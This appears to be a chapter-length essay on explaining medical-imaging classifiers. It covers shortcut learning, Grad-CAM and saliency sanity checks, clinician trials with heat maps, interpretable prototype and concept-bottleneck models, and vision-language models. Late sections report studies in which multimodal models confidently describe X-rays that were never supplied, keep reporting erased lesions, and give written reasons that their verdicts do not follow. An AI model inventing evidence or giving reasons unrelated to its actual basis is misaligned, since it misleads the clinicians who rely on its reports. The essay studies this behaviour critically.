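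The test sets contained only 100 images, and the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Müller and Berens's methods also require the cue to be labelled, at least during training. Neither study shows how to deal with a shortcut that nobody has identified, and the knee X-rays suggest that removing one shortcut may leave a network with several others.

### Beliefs that are true by luck

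In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published a paper against the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job instead, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is justified and true, but most philosophers agree that it isn't knowledge.

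A doctor relying on one of the COVID-19 networks could be in the same position as Smith. Because the network has done well in tests, the doctor reasonably assumes it recognises signs of the disease in the lungs. If it flags a patient because of the style of a letter on the X-ray, and the patient does have COVID-19, the doctor's belief is true and justified. But it depends on a false assumption about what the network responded to, much as Smith's depended on the false belief that Jones would get the job.

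The comparison fits the chest drain less well. A patient usually has a drain because a doctor found a collapsed lung, so it's no coincidence that a classifier that flags drains is right about 80 of the 89 patients it flags. Its correct verdicts on the patients it clears are a better example of luck. It clears 911 patients and is right about 891 of them, but it would have cleared those 891 even if their lungs had just collapsed and no drain had been put in yet. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that someone knows a thing only if they wouldn't believe it if it were false. By that standard, a doctor who relies on the classifier doesn't know that any of these 891 patients is free of a collapsed lung.

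A reliabilist could answer that a careful doctor relies only on the classifier's record and assumes nothing about what it responds to. That doctor avoids Smith's mistake, but may not know that the record was good because most of the patients with collapsed lungs had already been treated with a drain. A hospital could be lucky in this way for years, rather than just once like Smith, if its mix of patients stayed the same. If it then moved the classifier to the emergency department, where few patients have a drain yet, the classifier would miss nearly every collapsed lung.

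## Heat maps and other explanations added after training

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a trained model's output after the model has produced it. In medical imaging, this explanation is usually a heat map. If the X-ray scored "pneumonia 0.90" comes back with red over the lower left lung, a doctor will probably conclude that the classifier found pneumonia there, which is a much stronger conclusion than the calculation behind the colours supports.

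### How Grad-CAM colours an X-ray

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the most widely used methods, which works on convolutional networks such as CheXNet. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights across the picture and records how strongly each place matches it. This produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers with the same layout as the picture. A layer usually has hundreds of these maps, one for each set of weights. In the networks the paper describes, the last maps are 14 by 14, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide.

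Grad-CAM then works like this:

1. Run the image through the network and record the raw score y and the last layer's feature maps, A₁, A₂ and so on.
2. For each cell of each map, calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which y would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all Z cells of a map. This gives the map's weight, α.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
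5. Replace negative totals with zero, stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In symbols, for map k and the cell in row i and column j:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all cells

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k(i, j)), summed over all maps

A tiny network might have two feature maps of four cells each, with an average gradient of 0.5 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
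|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradients for map 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Map 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradients for map 2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| Heat map | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 |

Radiologists view an X-ray as though the patient were facing them, so the hot cell at the bottom right is the patient's lower left lung.

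The heat map leaves the two left-hand cells blank, as if they had made no difference, although they counted against pneumonia. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because they want to show only the features that raise the score. Averaging can also hide information. If the gradients for a feature map were 1, 1, −1 and −1, its weight would be zero and it would contribute nothing to the heat map, even though the score depended heavily on it.

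### The right lung for the wrong reason

Grad-CAM shows where in the image the score is sensitive. It doesn't show what the network responded to there, or why anything there should count as evidence of disease. Map 1 could respond to haze, a rib or the wire of a heart monitor, and the heat map would look the same if the numbers were the same.

A heat map's coarse grid is a serious problem when a shortcut lies on top of the disease. A chest drain goes into the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung, so the tube and the faint edge of the lung can easily fall in the same grid cell. In that case, a classifier that detected only the tube would still produce a map with red over the collapsed lung, which is what a doctor would hope to see.

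Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, give the example of a heat map that highlights a kidney. Nobody can tell from the map whether the machine recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in that area. They say this is because a single pixel means nothing by itself. If an explanation based on a hospital record singles out a patient's glucose level, however, the doctor knows what glucose is and can judge whether it should matter.

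A heat map is more informative when the shortcut is in a different part of the image from the disease, as with the letters at the edge of the COVID-19 X-rays. It helps little when the shortcut is spread across the whole image, as sharpness and contrast are.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

The drain example assumes that the map accurately reflects what the model computes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular types of heat map, also called saliency maps, fail an easy test of this. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look different from a trained network's. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and redrew the maps at each stage.

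Grad-CAM's maps and plain gradient maps, which colour each pixel by how much a small change to it would affect the score, both changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same. This method also uses gradients, but it discards the negative ones on the way back through the network, which produces crisp pictures that follow the outlines of objects. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

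In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. The networks could do this only by memorising, and they did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a method gives the same explanation whether a network was trained on CT scans with their real diagnoses or with random ones, the explanation can't show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

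Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network or any training. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. People may therefore find a map convincing because they recognise a bird in it, even if the map only reproduces outlines from the photograph.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the random-weights test depends on the task. It used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed, as plain gradients did. It probably failed earlier because a photograph of one bird on a plain background leaves a method little else to highlight. Failing the test counts against a method for a particular use, but not for every use, and passing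 shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images with collapsed lungs outlined and one of 14,863 with boxes drawn around pneumonia. They counted a highlighted pixel as correct if it lay inside the marked region, and summarised the results as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the region, recall is the share of the region that the map highlights, and a perfect map scores 1.

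| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all marked regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row comes from a single picture, made by averaging the regions marked in the other images and used for every patient. It beat seven of the eight methods on pneumonia. On collapsed lungs, Grad-CAM was not significantly different from it. Because each disease tends to appear in much the same places across patients, a heat map that marks the right part of the lung is weak evidence that the method located anything in that patient.

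XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, located disease best but failed the random-weights test on both collections. Guided Backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed for Adebayo and colleagues. Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if randomising the weights changed a map at least as much as switching to a different patient would. The threshold is sensible, but it shows how much a method's result depends on how people set up the test.

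They also compared maps from two networks that had the same design but were trained from different random starting points. For collapsed lungs, the similarity between the two sets of maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, where 1 means identical. Networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. The low scores don't necessarily mean the methods are flawed, since faithful maps should differ if the two networks rely on different features.

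*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten findings, such as fluid, collapse or a medical device, and three others outlined the same findings independently to provide a human benchmark. Pneumonia wasn't among the ten, because doctors diagnose it from more than the X-ray. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6 per cent worse than the benchmark radiologists' (24.0 per cent in the journal version), and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4 per cent less often.

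Results for individual findings differed widely from the averages. For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76 per cent worse than the radiologists', but for consolidation it was 56 per cent better. The networks detected support devices, such as tubes and wires, very well, with an area under the curve of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map lay on the device only 36 per cent of the time. A heat map might therefore fail to show that a classifier was relying on chest drains.

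The networks may instead have used some other sign to recognise patients who tend to have devices. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether a badly placed map results from the model or the method. This limits every test of this kind. If a network relies on the letter in the corner, a faithful map should highlight the corner, and it would score zero for overlap with the lungs. Agreement with radiologists is evidence that a map is faithful only if we already know that the network uses the same features as radiologists.

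### Fifteen maps of one X-ray

All these tests used convolutional networks from about 2018 to 2022. More recent work has added methods without settling which map is right. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* shows fifteen maps for the same classifier and pneumonia X-ray, all made with variants of two related methods that divide the classifier's score among the pixels. Several concentrate on the cloudy area in the lower lung, while others give considerable weight to normal anatomy and the background, a difference that a doctor who saw only one map would miss.

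Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) that this is to be expected, because methods start from different assumptions about what an explanation is. Plain gradients directly show a mathematical property of the model. In layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods behind the fifteen maps, an explanation is a set of contributions that add up approximately to the output. The method's inventors defended it mainly by how good the pictures looked. Selvaraju and colleagues defended Grad-CAM partly by how well it located objects. People who choose a method therefore also choose a standard of success, usually without noticing.

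Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026) report in *Med-CAM* that Grad-CAM maps of skin images break into separate blobs and spread into the surrounding skin, fine hairs and patches of glare, which they count as a flaw in Grad-CAM. But a classifier may be using the surrounding skin, in which case the untidy map would be accurate.

Their alternative is to find the smallest part of an image that is enough to preserve the classification. For each image, a small network learns a mask that blanks out as much as possible while keeping the classifier's output and internal values close to those for the original. The classification must also stay the same when random content replaces the blanked-out area. The resulting masks follow the edges of a mole closely. However, the skin classifier's average confidence rose from 75 per cent on the original images to 93 per cent on the masked ones. The mask preserves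 the category but not the score, so it can't show a doctor why the classifier was only 75 per cent confident. The classifier might also respond to the mask's sharp outline, which wasn't in the photograph.

### Changing the image until the verdict flips

A counterfactual image is a copy of the original changed just enough that the classifier puts it in a different category. It comes closer to showing *what* mattered. In the toy network from the start, dimming the top-right pixel from 0.9 to just under 0.35 lowers the output below 0.50. Changing any other single pixel, even to full black or full white, can't do that.

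With a real network, the smallest change is usually useless as an explanation because it is often invisible. The change has to be small and produce a believable image. In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, Murtaza (2026) criticises earlier methods that replace part of the image with fixed values or paste in a square from another image, because the result doesn't look like a possible scan.

Murtaza's method uses a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. One alters the images and the other is trained to distinguish altered images from real ones, so the first has to learn to make convincing changes. Training also requires that turning a diseased scan into a healthy one and back should recover the original, which discourages changes unrelated to the disease. Subtracting the new image from the old one shows what changed. But if such a system learns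 only from scans labelled healthy and diseased, the difference shows how the disease appears in that collection. It can explain a particular classifier only if that classifier's score guides the changes.

In 2023 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who had done the COVID-19 study, and two colleagues used this approach to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They generated pairs of images, one of which a classifier rated as more likely to be melanoma, and dermatologists described how the two differed. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the mole, but they also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

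A heat map could hardly have revealed the colour balance, because colour balance is a property of the whole image. The dermatologists were also essential, because software can produce a pair of images but can't judge which differences between them make medical sense.

This method can still mislead. A generator trained mostly on images of dark moles on pinkish skin may change the mole and the skin together, and the dermatologists will list both changes, although only one affects the score. Somebody then has to change each separately to find out which one it is. Mattioli and colleagues also point out that any verdict has arbitrarily many counterfactuals. A mole might stop being classified as melanoma if it were paler, or more symmetrical, or photographed in warmer colors, and the software usually shows only one of these changes.

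### Explanations that can be wrong

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that a Grad-CAM map is only a measurement. They compare it with an early microscope's view of a mitochondrion, which showed a shape like a striped jellybean but not that the mitochondrion produces energy. They define an explanation as a description in ordinary language of what the model does, which people can test by using it to predict the model's output on new images. For example, a first guess about a classifier might be "it distinguishes cows from camels". If the classifier then calls a cow in a desert a camel, "it distinguishes meadows from deserts" is a better explanation.

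Schirris and colleagues studied a published model that estimates risk in bowel cancer from microscope images of tissue. Earlier analyses suggested that disorganised tumour cells and tumour growing into fat raise the model's score, while healthy-looking tissue and immune cells lower it. The researchers moved a small window across the slides so that a feature gradually came into view, and watched the score.

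Fat mixed with tumour cells consistently raised it, as predicted. Healthy glands should have lowered it but often raised it a great deal. Immune cells lowered it in many places and raised it in others. The explanation was partly right, and unlike looking at a heat map, this test showed the researchers which parts to revise.

They also tried to measure how good an explanation is. A general model, GPT-4o, described 132 patches of tissue. It then received each description with one of four explanations and predicted whether the risk model had given the patch a high or a low score. The table shows the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

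| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The nonsense explanation did about as badly as expected, and reversing a good explanation reversed the result. But the detailed explanation did hardly better than the one-line version. The test used only 29 patches, which is very few. GPT-4o was also not especially good at reading tissue, so a stronger model might show a clearer difference between the detailed and one-line explanations.

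A false explanation can also predict a classifier's outputs very well, and better models won't fix this problem. Somebody who believed that the drain detector recognised collapsed lungs would still predict 971 of its 1,000 outputs correctly, and would be wrong only on the 29 patients who have a drain or a collapsed lung but not both. A test on ordinary patients would therefore make the false explanation look excellent. The moving window is the better half of the proposal because it lets researchers pick cases on which rival explanations disagree.

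Even an explanation that survived every such test would describe the classifier, not the disease.

### What doctors do with a heat map

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations can be useful for understanding how a model behaves in general, but not for making decisions about one patient. According to Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they rely on unsupported intuition. A doctor who sees red over the left lung on a heat map has to guess what the network found there, and will tend to guess what they would have found themselves.

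Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who called the same effect "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding a black box better. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can create misplaced confidence, and object to studies that measure trust by user satisfaction. Arun and colleagues mention a survey in which eye specialists rated Guided Backpropagation highly, although its maps had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues destroyed the network's weights.

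In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a bad model. In a randomised online study, 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases came with the output of an ordinary model, and others with the output of a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

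Without any model, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The difference between those two drops was not statistically significant, so the study found no clear evidence that heat maps protected clinicians from the biased model.

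These maps highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, according to Michigan Engineering, whose researchers ran the study. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the maps should have been easy to distrust. More of them would presumably have made this mistake if the irrelevant features had been inside the lungs. The clinicians worked from short written cases and couldn't examine anybody, so the study may overstate how much a doctor on a ward would rely on the model.

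A later study suggests that a persuasive explanation can also make bad advice slightly harder to reject. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw the suspicious region marked, and others saw similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, those with the marked region were right 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for the others. When it was wrong, neither kind of explanation did much to help physicians reject it, and the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent.

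Cinà and colleagues reply that doctors can learn to use explanations properly. They point out that researchers often misuse p-values, yet nobody takes that as a reason to give up significance testing. The comparison is weak for images. A textbook can teach the correct interpretation of a p-value, but training can't enable a doctor to tell from a heat map what the network recognised under the red patch.

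Their better reply is that developers need explanations even if doctors don't. A team that finds its model relying on something clinically absurd can drop it before spending years on a trial. Selvaraju and colleagues had already found that their maps helped untrained people pick the stronger of two networks when both made the same predictions. Developers can also test a suspicion in ways that a doctor with one patient can't. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that Grad-CAM maps of one network consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, as a radiologist would wish. Finer gradient maps of the same network also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and writing on the film. The maps couldn't establish that the network relied on the tubes, but its developers could erase the tubes from a few hundred images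 and see whether the scores changed.

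## Classifiers built to give reasons, and models that write them

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that where mistakes can do serious harm, developers should build models whose reasoning people can read, instead of adding heat maps and other explanations to opaque ones.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives several objections to explaining opaque models. The core of her case can be set out like this:

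1. People who make high-stakes decisions need to check how a model reached its output.
2. A separate explanation can't match a complicated model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model.
3. An explanation that is sometimes wrong, with no sign of when, doesn't let anyone check the output.
4. A model with readable reasoning can usually be about as accurate.
5. So people should use a readable model for high-stakes decisions.

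For the second premise, Rudin discusses COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists built a simple model of its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model could imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS never did.

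The second premise is a strong objection to stand-ins of this kind but a weaker one to experiments. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on X-rays and the scores changed, they learned something true about their networks without imitating them. Rudin would answer that partial truths often leave out too much. She shows two heat maps of the same dog photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look almost the same.

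The fourth premise is the most disputed. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a person, but three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on records from one Florida county. The simpler model's inputs are also less likely to contain a typing error. If each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of one, 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that readable models exist. When data is limited, many different models can usually reach nearly the same accuracy. She calls these models a Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably includes a readable one. D'Amour and colleagues worried about this same abundance of models, which also lets a drain detector score as well as a classifier that responds to the lungs.

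But "probably" allows for exceptions, and Rudin admits that readable models can be hard to find. Most of her evidence comes from tables of named facts, such as age, whereas an X-ray consists of brightness values. For images, she claims only that "some forms of interpretability" can be built in without losing accuracy.

### Comparing a picture with known cases

One such form is the prototype network, which Rudin developed with Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and others. It classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of images it was trained on:

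1. The early layers turn the image into a grid, with a list of numbers describing each part.
2. During training, the network selects parts of training images as prototypes for each category, such as the head of a typical blue jay.
3. For a new image, it finds the parts most similar to each prototype and scores the similarity.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each category. The highest total decides the verdict.

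If a classifier scores a breast mass 0.8 for similarity to one known cancer and 0.3 for another, and gives those scores weights of 2 and 1, the total for cancer is 1.9. The doctor can see both earlier cases beside the new one. These comparisons, unlike a heat map, are the calculation that produced the verdict.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a mammogram classifier that gives reasons, built in 2021 by Alina Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin. Radiologists judge a mass partly by its edge, because a mass with a smooth edge is usually harmless and a spiky edge suggests cancer. For some of the training images, radiologists marked the edges pixel by pixel, and training penalised the network for using irrelevant parts of the picture. Given a new mammogram, the model highlights the relevant area, compares it with typical edges and estimates the probability of cancer. Its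 area under the curve was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists.

A radiologist who disagrees with this model can dispute its reasons by arguing that the highlighted area is not the edge of the mass, or that the edge looks nothing like the one in the earlier case.

### A verdict that passes through named findings

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for a short list of named findings, then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone, without using the image again. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. Developers need training images labelled with both the findings and the diagnosis.

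Suppose a chest X-ray model uses three findings: a white patch in the lung, airways visible as dark branches inside a patch, and signs that the lung has shrunk. The dark branches suggest that fluid has filled the air sacs around the airways. Shrinkage counts against pneumonia here, because a partly collapsed lung can also look white.

| | Score | Weight | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
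| White patch | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Dark airways in a patch | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Shrunken lung | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Constant | | | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| Output | | | 0.90 | 0.38 |

The model outputs "pneumonia 0.90". The doctor looks at the X-ray, decides that the white patch is only a fold of skin, and changes the patch's score from 0.9 to 0. The output drops to 0.38, so with a threshold of 0.50 the model no longer classifies the X-ray as pneumonia.

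The doctor should also set the score for dark airways to 0, since there can't be dark airways inside a patch that doesn't exist. This lowers the output to 0.15. The model didn't make this second change itself because a weighted sum contains no rule connecting the two findings. Even so, as with MYCIN, the doctor can check a claim about the patient before judging the conclusion.

### What stays hidden

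Nobody can tell how the first stage got from the pixels to 0.9 for a white patch, so that step is as opaque as CheXNet. The design is still an improvement because a doctor can check the X-ray for a white patch, but can't tell from the X-ray whether the classifier had a good reason for "pneumonia".

The scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) mentions this problem, known as leakage, as a weakness of concept bottlenecks. Suppose pneumonia is more common among patients X-rayed with a portable machine. If developers train both stages together, the network could learn to raise the patch score from 0.7 to 0.9 whenever it detects that machine. This would add 0.6 to the total, and the doctor would see only a higher patch score.

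Prototypes have a different problem, because the network may measure similarity differently than a person would. In Rudin's example, a network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by matching four parts of a photograph to prototypes. She writes in the caption that one match "seems to be comparing the bird's head" and that another "seems to consider the abdomen and leg". For each match, the network provides two patches and a similarity score, and a person has to guess what the patches have in common.

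Grote points out that deep networks, unlike people, tend to rely more on texture than on shape. A mass could therefore match an earlier cancer because of its grain or brightness while the radiologist assumes the match is based on its spiky edge. Marking the edges during training influences which parts of the image the network uses, but it doesn't determine which features of those parts the network responds to.

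### What readable designs cost in accuracy

Huang and colleagues compared several designs on medical images. The figures for the first three collections below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each category so that rare categories count as much as common ones. The chest X-ray figures are the area under the curve, multiplied by 100.

| Design | Skin lesions | Blood cells | Bone-marrow cells | Chest X-rays |
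|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque final layer on a pretrained encoder | 76.4 | 98.3 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| Prototypes (ProtoViT) | 76.6 | 99.3 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Diagnostic criteria in words (Explicd) | 76.1 | 98.4 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| Learned concepts (DDxBasis) | 86.1 | 99.4 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Best published specialised models | 85.3–87.5 | 98.9–99.0 | 71.4–75.7 | 82.3–84.4 |

The comparison isn't perfectly even. For example, ProtoViT's method retrains the whole encoder, and the specialised models come from studies with their own procedures. But it gives Rudin's fourth premise a good deal of support, because the best readable design matches the specialised models on skin lesions, beats them on bone-marrow cells and does slightly worse on chest X-rays.

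DDxBasis learns 144 concepts without labels rather than using a bottleneck of named findings. It groups the concepts into four to six scales, each running between two groups of diagnoses, and software then proposes names for the scales. Some scales match no known medical term, and clinicians have not yet checked the names in a blinded test.

Models restricted to concepts expressed in words had mixed results. LF-CBM scored 79.7 on chest X-rays but only 50.6 on bone-marrow cells, where its encoder could recognise just 4 of 30 terms for the cells. PCBM-h came within 1.1 points of DDxBasis on chest X-rays by adding an unexplained part to the calculation. Across the collections, that part supplied between 35 and 79 per cent of the margin behind its classifications. How much performance a model loses by giving readable reasons therefore depends on whether medicine already has words for what distinguishes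 the categories, and whether the software can recognise what those words describe.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much corrections could help. For each skin image, they replaced the evidence from the most misleading scale with the average for the true diagnosis, and balanced accuracy rose from 82.3 to 94.8. This is a best case, since a doctor would have to know the diagnosis to choose the right correction.

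They then planted a shortcut by drawing a green dot on 90 per cent of the melanomas in the training images and 5 per cent of the other lesions. When the dot appeared on the wrong lesions in testing, accuracy fell by 25.1 points. One end of one scale accounted for 83 per cent of the dot's evidence for melanoma, and the naming software labelled that end "a green dot". Removing that scale raised accuracy on the misleading images from 58.1 to 78.0 per cent. They also found a real shortcut in the chest X-rays, where one scale followed the direction of the beam, which differs for very ill patients X-rayed in bed.

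### Grote's comparison of three responses

Grote compares readable designs, explanations added after training, and reliance on a track record. He asks whether each helps people find out if a model will work in other hospitals, and whether it helps doctors make good decisions with the model.

Explanations added afterwards can expose glaring shortcuts, but they usually cover one image at a time and so reveal little about how the model works as a whole. Grote thinks the track records of classifiers aren't comparable to those of drugs. A drug's effect in a trial often carries over to ordinary practice, while a classifier can fail at another hospital in the same city. One system for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many photographs impossible for it to grade. A good overall record also doesn't help a doctor decide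 when to overrule the model.

He favours interpretability by design, because building medical knowledge into a model makes it more likely to rely on the right features and lets doctors notice when it doesn't. If this makes the model somewhat less accurate, he would still choose one that people understand reasonably well over one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others.

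His support comes with reservations. He doubts that very simple models, such as short decision trees, can replace deep networks for images, so he defends mixtures like the mammography model. Nobody had shown how that model compared with an unrestricted network, or that it reduced doctors' mistakes. The model also depends on diagnostic criteria that doctors already understand. Research on much simpler models has found that people can overlook glitches in them when shown too much information.

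Grote also wonders whether the difference between a built-in explanation and an added one is clear, since an attention map could sit inside a network's last layers or on top of them. A partial test is to delete the explanation and see whether the classifier still gives the same verdict. It does without a heat map, but a prototype network can't give a verdict without its similarity scores.

### Models that write out their reasons

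General models that take both images and text can give a verdict with written reasons, such as "pneumonia, because there is a white patch in the lower left lung". This resembles the output of a concept bottleneck, but the usual design doesn't force the model to base its verdict on the patch. The model writes its text piece by piece, using the image, the question and the text so far. A model that has learned from thousands of radiology reports could mention a white patch simply because reports of pneumonia usually do.

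The reasons describe the basis of the verdict only if the findings come from the image and the verdict depends on the findings.

The simplest way to test whether a model's explanation depends on the image is to leave the image out. *CheXthought* (2026) describes prompting several models to interpret a chest X-ray and reason step by step, without supplying an X-ray. Every response included signs of disease. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) had already found that models kept high accuracy on medical questions after the images were removed, and often produced confident but false explanations.

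In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images that were not supplied. On average, the models confidently described details of the absent image more than 60 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of absent medical images were skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. Asadi and colleagues saw no difference between the image descriptions in reasoning written without an image and those written with one.

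Researchers trained a small language model on questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. Using only patterns in the questions, it beat the leading image models on a held-out test, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A convincing description of an X-ray is therefore poor evidence that a model used the X-ray, though this result doesn't show that models ignore images when they have them.

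### Swapping the patient and erasing the disease

Lotfinia and colleagues repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. When the new X-ray had the opposite label, the four systems whose answers tended to follow the label changed only 48 to 60 per cent of their originally correct answers. They also changed 18 to 26 per cent of them when the label was the same. The systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the area that radiologists had marked.

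Swapping one picture for another changes everything in it at once. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, removed only the disease. They took 219 images with an outlined abnormality, such as a polyp in the bowel, and used software to make two altered copies of each. In one copy, the software replaced the abnormality with matching tissue. In the other, it filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the abnormality alone, to check that a model wasn't just reacting to the editing.

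Nine commercial models answered a yes-or-no question about each image:

| Image | Share on which the models reported the finding |
|---|---|
| Original | 82.9–88.8% |
| Abnormality erased | 41.1–61.6% |
| Different image with no abnormality | 9.0–30.9% |
| Blank grey image | 0% |

The models used the images, since none reported a finding on a blank one. But they often reported a polyp or tumour after it had been erased, perhaps because they were responding to its surroundings. Imperfect erasing doesn't seem to be the main cause. Specialists accepted 20 of the 36 erasures in one sample, and the models still reported the finding 43.3 per cent of the time on those 20.

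Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images altered in this way. It wrongly reported only 9.6 per cent of the erased abnormalities and still got 84.9 per cent of the originals right. However, it did no better than the model it was built from on 103 pairs of unedited images from the same patients' bowel examinations, so its improvement may not extend to the images doctors use.

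The models weren't asked for written reasons in either study. But if a model reports a polyp that is no longer in the picture, any sentence it adds about the polyp's shape or colour can't be describing what it was shown.

### Changing the reasons and watching the verdict

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether the verdict depends on the findings. They let a model reason about a medical image, then changed one detail in its text. If the model had placed a mass in the right lung, they could change "right" to "left". They inserted the altered text as though the model had just written it, let the model answer, and counted how often the answer changed to fit the new reasoning.

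The figure was 73.5 per cent for LLaVA-Med and 61.6 per cent for MedGemma. When the same text appeared as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3 and 55.9 per cent. So the written reasons influence these models' answers, but the answer often stays the same when the stated reason changes. Both models were worst at following changes between left and right.

A high score on this test is only partly reassuring, because a model's verdict can follow from its written reasons even when those reasons have little to do with the patient. The test changed the text but not the image, so a model that followed the altered text could be contradicting the image. LLaVA-Med, which scored higher, also answered yes to every X-ray question from Lotfinia and colleagues, regardless of the image it received.

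### When the model misreads the picture

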